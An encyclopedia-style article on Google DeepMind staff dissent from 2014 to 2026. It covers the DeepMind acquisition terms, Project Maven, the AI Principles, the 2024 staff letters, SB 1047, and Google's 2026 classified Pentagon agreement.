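# Google DeepMind staff dissent over AI safety and military use

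## What DeepMind was promised, and how its technology reached military customers, 2014 to 2023

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence (AI) division and makes its Gemini models. It grew out of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Since 2024, some of its staff have opposed the company's leadership over how governments should regulate AI, what companies should disclose about its risks, and whether Google may sell the division's technology to militaries. The dispute over military sales goes back to promises that Google and DeepMind's founders made between 2014 and 2018.

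Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He oversees DeepMind, which builds AI models, and Google Cloud, which sells computing power and AI services, including DeepMind's models, to companies and governments. Some of those government customers are militaries. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, led it until August 2026, with Legg as its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis then became the division's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now runs the division and reports to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini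 app, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. He is not responsible for selling cloud services to defence ministries.

### The terms of the 2014 sale

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating, and wanted Google's money and computing power without losing control of the lab. Hodson spoke to 25 sources, most of them anonymous.

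One of the terms concerned military use. The public knows it only through descriptions, which differ slightly. Shane's May 2018 New York Times article, *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, placed the term in the acquisition agreement itself and said it covered military and surveillance purposes. Hassabis has put it as "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes", as quoted in Turner's 2026 *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Alex Turner was a research scientist at the division who resigned over its military work, so he is a party to the dispute. TIME's April 2025 article, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, describes the term as covering military or weapons purposes.

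The wording matters because armies buy many things besides weapons. An army could use DeepMind's software to run its payroll under a ban on weapons, but presumably not under a ban on military purposes. The broader reading has better support because all three versions contain the word "military".

It is much less certain how far the promise legally bound Google. If Shane's account is right, it was a written contract term. But after the sale Google owned the company to which it had made the promise, so it is hard to see who would have sued Google for breaking it. In 2025, TIME wrote that the pledge "is no more". It is unclear when it lapsed, or whether anyone formally ended it.

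### The ethics board

In the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed a separate document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drawn up, according to one person familiar with the transaction. Hodson reported that it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might be developed. The same source thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal grounds for keeping that technology out of Google's sole control. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

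Of these arrangements, the Ethics Board has the best evidence of legal backing, but that evidence comes from a single anonymous source. The arrangement also did not cover the subject of the later dispute. By Hodson's description, the board was to have authority over AGI, so a model that fell short of AGI could be sold to an army without the board having a say.

TIME reported in 2024 that the board met only once and that Google's company-wide AI Principles soon replaced it. But Hodson still described the board in the present tense nine months after Google published those principles. Perhaps the agreement formally stayed in force after the board stopped meeting.

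### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The AI Principles came out of a protest, mostly by people outside DeepMind, over a different contract. Google had won a share of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video and could have improved the targeting of drone strikes. Some executives expected controversy, and in September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, emailed colleagues advising them not to mention AI in publicity about the contract.

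About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 asking for a clear policy that neither the company nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Shane reported about a dozen resignations. A week later, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number at "dozens". The lower figure seems more reliable because Shane's article drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former staff.

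DeepMind employees also protested against the contract, though Shane doesn't say how many, and the lab's executives said they were completely opposed to military and surveillance work. Some people in Google's other AI teams were uneasy too. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped oversee Google Brain's Toronto research lab, had left the United States in the 1980s partly to avoid taking Defense Department money. Jeff Dean, who then ran all of Google's AI work, told a developers' conference in May 2018 that he had signed a letter against using machine learning in autonomous weapons, according to *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*.

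Google gave way and confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June 2018, it published the AI Principles, as the news agency AP reported. This set a precedent for staff who later opposed military work, because Google had agreed to give up a contract within months of a petition and some resignations. One engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company afterwards cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

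The principles themselves consist of seven objectives, such as social benefit and the avoidance of unfair bias, followed by four kinds of application that Google undertook not to "design or deploy":

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, along with any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
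- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google dropped the weapons exclusion (the second item) and the third item's bar on surveillance when it rewrote the principles in February 2025.

Even while it was in force, the exclusion was narrower than its reputation suggested. Apart from weapons, whether it covered a technology depended on that technology's principal purpose or implementation. A general-purpose language model is made to read and write text, and it does not obviously become a technology for injuring people when an officer uses it to summarise reports, even if those reports feed into a decision to strike. The item on overall harm also allowed Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if Google itself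 believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

The exclusion also did not rule out military customers altogether. Directly below the list, Google wrote in 2018 that it would continue its work with governments and the military "in many other areas". It gave cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as examples, and said it would actively look for more such work.

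Under the seventh objective, when judging whether a use might be harmful, Google would also consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing custom solutions. Its later cloud contracts with governments rely on much the same distinction between supplying an ordinary product and building something to order.

The AI Principles were much weaker than the promise DeepMind had obtained when it was acquired in 2014. Every version of that promise ruled out military purposes altogether, while the Principles ruled out certain products and still allowed military customers. If the Principles replaced DeepMind's own arrangements, as TIME reported of the ethics board, the lab exchanged a strict rule for a looser one just as the Maven protesters seemed to have won.

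### The autonomous weapons pledge

In the same year DeepMind also signed, as an organisation, a public pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a human deciding to fire. The pledge was separate from Google's own rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised it, and signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Dean signed as individuals. Other signatories included Raia Hadsell, later a vice-president of research at the division, and Jay Yagnik, who leads large parts of Google's AI work.

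Unlike the weapons exclusion, the pledge does not cover weapons that a human fires. But it also rules out support, which can be indirect, whereas the exclusion covered only what Google would "design or deploy". On Turner's strict reading, a signatory who stays at a company while it sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants autonomous weapons is supporting those weapons. One could answer that supplying a general-purpose model is no more support for a weapon than supplying electricity is. The pledge does not make clear which reading is right, and it sets up no body to hear complaints.

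### DeepMind loses its distance from Google

For some years DeepMind's independence helped protect these promises. The lab stayed in London, set its own research agenda and had a sympathiser in Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive at the time. Hassabis also had the loyalty of researchers whom Google did not want to lose to competitors. But the lab depended on its owner for money, and it lost £282 million in 2017.

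The first visible loss was in health care. DeepMind Health, a division under Suleyman, had built an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was deteriorating. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, Google announced that it would fold the division into its new Google Health. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved and that none would without the hospitals' consent. DeepMind Health, too, had an outside review panel, and one member had quit in 2017, worried that it was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight.

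DeepMind's leaders then negotiated with Alphabet for a new legal structure that would secure their independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups. Alphabet, by now under Pichai, called off the talks in late April 2021. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The 2014 plan had been for a board that could withhold technology from Google.

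Hassabis told his biographer, in a passage that Turner quotes, that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, through a structure that would work whether or not the people in it trusted each other. He said he later focused on building real trust, so that he would be included in decisions about safety. That may be a sound view of how large companies work, but it means that staff who wanted the old promises kept had to rely on Hassabis's influence over Pichai, with no contract or board to fall back on.

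In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. DeepMind had been best known for a program that played the board game Go, and the merged lab was now responsible for the models that Google's products would run on.

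### From the lab to a defence ministry

Those models reach militaries through ordinary cloud contracts. DeepMind trains a model, and Google offers it as a Google Cloud service alongside data storage and computing power. When a government signs a contract with Google Cloud, its ministries can use these services. If the defence ministry is among them, it can run its own data through DeepMind's technology. DeepMind's staff don't have to design anything for military use or know who the customer is. In April 2024 an employee of the lab admitted to TIME that whether to take on military work was no longer really up to DeepMind.

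Google Cloud's terms of service and acceptable use policy govern what customers may do with its products. The policy forbids using them for "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury", which, read literally, would stop an army from using them for much of what armies do in war. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company has only limited insight into how government customers use its infrastructure. Google may therefore be unable to tell whether a military is breaking the policy, in which case an assurance that customers have agreed to the rules is weak evidence that they follow them.

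DeepMind's staff came to see this through Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google says that Nimbus serves Israeli government ministries on its ordinary commercial cloud and is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" related to weapons or intelligence services. This could mean that the Israeli military is not a customer for anything sensitive, or only that Google did not set the project up for such work, which would leave open what the ministries actually run. In April 2024 TIME reported that Google had a direct contract, under Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli military. The following month a group of DeepMind employees cited that report in a letter to their leadership.

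## The letters of 2024 on whistleblowing, military contracts and California's AI safety bill

That letter, dated 16 May 2024, circulated only inside the company until TIME reported on it three months later. DeepMind employees also signed two public letters that year, in June and September, with staff of other AI companies. Both concerned the dangers of advanced AI, regardless of who the customer was.

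### The military letter

Nearly 200 people signed the May letter, about 5% of DeepMind's staff according to TIME, which implies a workforce of a little under 4,000. The count is fairly reliable because TIME saw a copy and spoke to five people who knew about the letter, though the names are not public. Nobody knows what the other 95% thought. Some presumably disagreed, while others may have agreed but worried about their jobs, or may never have seen the letter.

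The signatories did not name any army and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". But they linked to TIME's report on Google's contract with the Israeli military, and to stories alleging that this military used AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets in Gaza. Other linked stories alleged that Israel's government required the country's weapons firms to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon.

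They based their argument on Google's AI Principles of 2018. "Any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing", they wrote, hurt DeepMind's position as a leader in responsible AI and went against those principles. This overstates the principles, which left room for other work with militaries. A weaker claim is easier to defend. The principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and if Google couldn't see what its military customers were doing, it couldn't be sure its technology wasn't contributing to either. Even this claim depends on counting a customer's misuse as a breach by Google, which had only promised not to "design or deploy" such things itself.

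The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders to:

- investigate the allegations that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- set up a governance body to keep military customers from using the technology in future.

The governance body would have resembled the ethics board that DeepMind's founders wanted in 2014. The signatories wrote that they believed DeepMind's leadership shared their concerns, so they seem to have seen Google Cloud as the opponent. But DeepMind's leaders did not run Google Cloud and probably could not have cut off its customers without Pichai's agreement.

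Executives had to respond at a DeepMind town hall in June, where chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim answered the question. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its customers. She added that she was proud of Google's record on responsible AI, and that it was why she had joined and stayed.

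The signatories wanted to know what armies were doing with general-purpose technology bought from another part of the company. They hadn't accused DeepMind of building weapons. Ibrahim offered no investigation that might have answered their question, so the complaint would still stand even if everything she said were true.

Google told TIME that it complied with its AI Principles and repeated its statement that Project Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive military work. The signatories had already objected to this wording in May, pointing out that Google had not denied that its technology enabled violence, or surveillance that violates accepted norms. One of them told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". This criticism seems right. Google could have settled the matter by saying that the Israeli military did not use its AI for surveillance or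 targeting, but it didn't, perhaps because that would have been false or because Google didn't know.

Three months after the letter, four people told TIME that Google had met none of the demands. One said staff had received "no meaningful response from leadership". The 2018 petition against Project Maven, which helped end a contract, had about twenty times as many signatures, and some employees also resigned.

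### A right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published on 4 June 2024, asked AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. All thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI or DeepMind. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter. Hinton had by then left Google.

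The signatories reasoned that AI companies know a great deal about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, yet have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. A researcher who thought her employer was about to release a dangerous model might have no illegal act to report, because no law yet covered the danger.

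The signatories called on companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit", such as shares an employee has already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
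3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding, since companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. But the signatories accepted that staff should use a company's anonymous channel before going public if it had an adequate one. A company worried about leaks could therefore have largely protected itself by building such a channel.

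Two of the letter's thirteen signatories came from DeepMind. Ramana Kumar was a former AGI safety researcher at the lab, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. Neel Nanda still worked there. The other eleven, including all six who stayed anonymous, came from OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee of either company who signed by name. Current OpenAI staff may have had more to fear from their employer than he did, but one signature is very little evidence.

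The letter criticized Google only in general terms, and its signatories gave no example of Google silencing anyone. The best-known case was at OpenAI. It had made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements or forfeit stock worth up to millions of dollars, according to a Vox report cited in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI said it had since removed those terms. DeepMind staff did not protest against their own non-disparagement clauses until 2026. The letter's complaint about secrecy applied to Google more directly, because Google was also building powerful models and had few duties to disclose what it knew about them.

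Two weeks after the letter came out, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of a pending AI safety bill by quoting the letter's first paragraphs. The committee attributed them to current and former OpenAI employees, overlooking Kumar and Nanda. It also recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which legislators then added. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add them because industry insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

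### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It applied mainly to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. These thresholds left out almost every startup but would have covered the largest models of a company like Google.

The bill mainly aimed to make developers prepare for "critical harm" before it happened, such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone create, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under the June version, which legislators later amended, developers had to do three things before training a model: secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that named the tests they would run. Before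 using or releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not release it. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and California's attorney general could sue those who broke the rules.

SB 1047 would have closed much of the gap in whistleblower protection that the June signatories had described. An employee could have reported a model capable of critical harm to the attorney general or the state labour commissioner without having to show that the company had broken another law.

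### The staff letter and Google's opposition

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in late August. On 9 September, employees of several AI companies published a statement urging the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms. Around 120 current and former employees signed the statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

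Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signatories and cited a breakdown from the San Francisco Standard. Thirty-seven signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These figures exclude former employees and anonymous signatories, so at least 19 signatories had a DeepMind connection.

DeepMind thus supplied more than half of the employees who contradicted their own company. Still, 19 people were only about half a percent of the lab, and about a tenth of the number who had signed the military letter. The September statement probably put many sympathisers off because it was public and opposed Google's lobbying on a pending bill, whereas the military letter was internal and appealed to a policy that Google said it followed. The difference in signatures therefore doesn't show that DeepMind's staff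 cared ten times as much about military use as about catastrophic risk.

The Markup reported that Google had told lawmakers SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Google worried that strict rules in one state would push research and investment elsewhere. The concern is reasonable even for someone who takes the risks seriously, because a lab that moves away partly escapes the state's rules.

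The California Chamber of Commerce, also an opponent, argued that an early version asked developers to judge whether a model was safe before they had trained it, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed that this made little sense and removed the exemption that had caused the problem. The Chamber also objected that developers might be held liable for uses they could not foresee or block. Meta feared that such liability would discourage companies from releasing models openly. Among people who had worked on AI at Google, Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, formerly of Google Cloud, opposed it.

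In its letter on the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the required safety protocols were similar to frameworks that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted voluntarily. So the disagreement was largely over whether the state should be able to enforce such frameworks. Wiener argued that it should, because nobody could be sure who would be in charge of the companies a few years later. DeepMind's history gives his argument some support, since the founders' arrangements with Google from 2014 had not lasted.

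Google's view of the whistleblower protections is less clear. The Markup found that the big companies had said little about them, even in long letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but his main reason differed from Google's. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting.

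The point about small models is true but a weak reason to leave large ones unregulated. The point about settings applies better to harms like discrimination than to those SB 1047 targeted, because a model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous wherever someone gets access to it. Newsom did accept that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied that companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable and rarely served the public well (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

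A year later Newsom signed a less strict bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report certain serious dangers or breaches of the law. Such protection was the part of SB 1047 closest to the demands of *A Right to Warn*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not require developers to be able to shut their models down.

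### Hassabis's standards body

Google's lobbying doesn't show that DeepMind's own leaders opposed regulation. Hassabis had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2026 he went much further and set out a plan for regulating the most advanced models.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds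 on them would count as a frontier model.

At first, companies would voluntarily hand over such models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could quickly become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the US. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

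In its final, compulsory stage, Hassabis's plan would be stricter than SB 1047 in one important way, because an outside body would test models and could keep them off the market. Under the bill, developers would have assessed their own models, and in the June version outside auditors would have checked their compliance from 2028. Hassabis's definition of a frontier model also partly addresses Newsom's objection about size, because a small model with dangerous abilities could qualify if the benchmarks measured those abilities.

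In other ways the plan is weaker:

- It begins as a voluntary scheme, and Hassabis sets no date for making it compulsory.
- The labs would fund the body and, to begin with, help to develop its tests, so it might end up too close to the companies it was supposed to check.
- Reviews would happen before release, so a company could apparently use a dangerous model internally without one. The June version of SB 1047 also covered a developer's own use.
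- Hassabis proposes no fines or lawsuits, though exclusion from the US market would be a heavy penalty in itself.
- He offers no protection for whistleblowers. When he mentions the labs' employees, it is to recommend "vetting key personnel".

The lack of whistleblower protection may matter most to the staff who signed the 2024 letters, who had asked for a way to raise the alarm when their own company was wrong. Hassabis wants companies to submit models to outside testers. This could catch some of the same dangers, but only those the tests were designed to find, and only in models the company handed over.

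Google's opposition to SB 1047 can also be reconciled with Hassabis's proposal, because a company can oppose a state law and support a national one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic all preferred national rules to a patchwork of state ones. Circumstances had also changed. According to Axios, fears about cyberattacks had already led US officials to improvise regulation of new models twice that summer. Hassabis may have changed his mind since 2024, or he may have wanted something like his proposal all along. His essay doesn't mention SB 1047.

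Two weeks after he published it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, among the signatories.

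## From the end of the weapons exclusion to the Pentagon agreement, 2025 and 2026

The DeepMind employees who signed the May 2024 military letter had based their argument on Google's AI Principles. Nine months later, Google deleted the passage they relied on. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the change on 4 February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, a blog post that also presented the company's yearly progress report.

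### The rewritten AI Principles

Google removed the whole list of applications that it had promised in its 2018 *AI Principles* not to pursue. It replaced the list with three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration. Under the second aim, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The text still refers to international law, but nothing replaced the bans on weapons and surveillance.

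Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments that share democratic values working together to build AI that "supports national security". These are good reasons to revise a seven-year-old document and to work with governments, which the 2018 text already allowed, but they don't explain why Google had to drop weapons from the list. The words "weapons" and "surveillance" don't appear in the post.

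From then on, Google would assess whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks" and consider whether the customer wanted custom research or a widely available product. Neither test was new, but in 2018 Google had ruled out weapons regardless of how the benefits and risks compared.

Two months later, Hassabis told TIME, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental principle had always been to weigh benefits against harms. Turner objected that Hassabis had himself announced the removal of the prohibitions, so the two statements could not both be true. Turner is right. The weighing test is old, but considering a weapons contract on its merits is a different policy from refusing to consider it at all.

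Hassabis had made a more defensible claim in February, that Google's values and intent had not changed (Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them.

Several Google employees expressed dismay on Memegen, an internal message board, as Langley reported in *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (2025). At a company-wide meeting in Paris, Pichai read out an AI-written summary of staff questions that ended "Why did we remove this section?" According to NBC Philadelphia's *Google AI chief tells employees company has ‘all the ingredients'*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered that some of the strict prohibitions "don't jibe well with the more nuanced conversations that we're having now". Walker said he had worked on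 the change with Hassabis, Manyika and others since 2024, so Google's leaders began to rethink the exclusion in the same year that DeepMind staff were appealing to it. The posts and questions came from Google employees in general, so they are weak evidence of what DeepMind's staff thought.

### The petition to Jeff Dean and the court brief

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, meaning suppliers could set no limits beyond the law. In February Anthropic refused to give up its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

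After Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people in January, Turner began campaigning for Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He widened the campaign when he learned of the Pentagon's demand. He reasoned that Google could lose a hundred ordinary engineers without much trouble but would struggle to replace a few star researchers. The most important of these was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-led Gemini and had signed the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge.

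In late February Turner wrote a petition urging Dean to refuse any military deal that crossed basic red lines on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few friends helped collect signatures. By Turner's count, about 250 people signed within a day or two, while Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* put the number at over 100. The lower figure may come from an earlier stage of the petition. Turner describes the signatories once as staff of DeepMind and Google Research and once as DeepMind employees, so the number from DeepMind may have been somewhat below 250.

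In March, Dean signed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The signatories, who worked at several AI companies, described themselves as having "direct knowledge of what these systems can and cannot do", as Field (2026) reported in *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup*. Turner counted 18 signatures from DeepMind and says he was responsible for eight of them. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief on the company's behalf, arguing that the government could otherwise use the same threat against Google, but the company did not file one.

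Turner thinks the brief made the Pentagon more wary of Google. He cites a New York Times report that some officials remembered Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and worried that the company might back out again. If he is right, the signatures influenced the Pentagon for a while, though not Google's leadership. The Pentagon signed with Google seven weeks later.

### Turner's counterproposal

Turner expected that a simple request to refuse a bad deal would produce a contract that only looked better, so he took holiday to write a 25-page alternative. Its contract language would forbid untargeted profiling of people and targeting without human control, but allow uses such as missile defence. Auditors would check compliance under rules that protected military secrets.

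Inside Google, a seven-member review body would advise on such contracts:

- The chief scientist would appoint its members. Google Cloud would hold two of the seven seats, and members would step aside when their own deals came up.
- It could delay a contract by ten days at most.
- It would advise the chief scientist and Pichai in private. If they overruled it, a yearly transparency report to all AI employees would disclose the fact.
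- Google could not dissolve it without giving notice and publishing its outstanding findings of non-compliance.

The review body could not have vetoed a contract. Turner was relying on embarrassment, since executives might hesitate to overrule the body if thousands of their staff would later read about it. He had designed the yearly report and the dissolution rules to stop Google from dropping the arrangement as quietly as it had dropped the weapons exclusion.

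What follows comes from Turner alone. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner sent it to them and got no reply. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He offered to fly to London to answer questions. The senior staff never gave him a verdict, and Google signed with the Pentagon a few weeks later. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason he did not know about.

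He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. The proposal could then have given Google a principled reason to walk away from the contract, but not a way to keep it. Another weakness was that it depended on the chief scientist appointing good people. Dean left Google in August, and Pichai might have chosen a successor less interested in restraining him.

### The April letter and the agreement

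Senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, one DeepMind researcher told Transformer. Turner disagreed and circulated a memo pointing to Google's large government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. Woo had already reported the talks in *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties*.

On Monday 27 April, Google employees published an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 560 had signed it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and Transformer reported more than 600. A week later an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total had reached about a thousand. These totals cover all of Google, with no breakdown for DeepMind, so they can't be compared with the roughly 200 DeepMind employees who signed in 2024. The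 letter asked for more than the petition to Dean had. Turner signed it even though he thought refusing every classified contract was the wrong place to draw the line.

Google signed the agreement on the day the letter came out, and The Information broke the news within hours. Staff learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. The closest Google came to announcing it was a note from Walker in that Monday's internal newsletter, in which he supported what he called a consensus on the "lawful use of AI" but didn't mention a deal. A later memo to staff said that Google "proudly" works with the US military. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the agreement, and called the secrecy "pretty indicting".

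Google has not published the contract. What the public knows of its wording comes from The Information, and Reuters could not verify that report, as The Jerusalem Post noted. Google did confirm that it had amended an existing contract. Four of the reported terms matter most:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the US or for autonomous weapons, a term that covers the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
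- Google gets no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions by the government.
- Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" is different from "shall not" and places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He read the term on safety settings as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's gave none. But he cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee.

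The second term is also weaker than it appears, because the words about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If they do, the parties did not even express a wish to avoid supervised mass surveillance of Americans.

### One request under three sets of rules

Suppose a military unit wants Gemini to pick out people in drone footage and send their positions to a weapon that fires without a human approving the target.

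Under the 2018 principles, Google could not have built this system, because its purpose would be to injure people. It is less clear whether Google could have supplied only Gemini while the unit built the rest. Google, which decided how to interpret its own rules, could have argued that a general-purpose model isn't a weapon. But the exclusion also covered technologies whose principal "implementation" was to facilitate injury, and Google would arguably have been deploying such a technology if it knew about the use and kept providing the service.

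The 2025 principles don't rule out the request in advance. Google would have to weigh benefits against risks, check the use against international law and ask whether there was "appropriate human oversight". Since nobody would approve the targets, the natural answer is no, and Google should refuse. But an executive who wanted the contract could argue that a commander who chose the area and hours of operation was overseeing the system appropriately.

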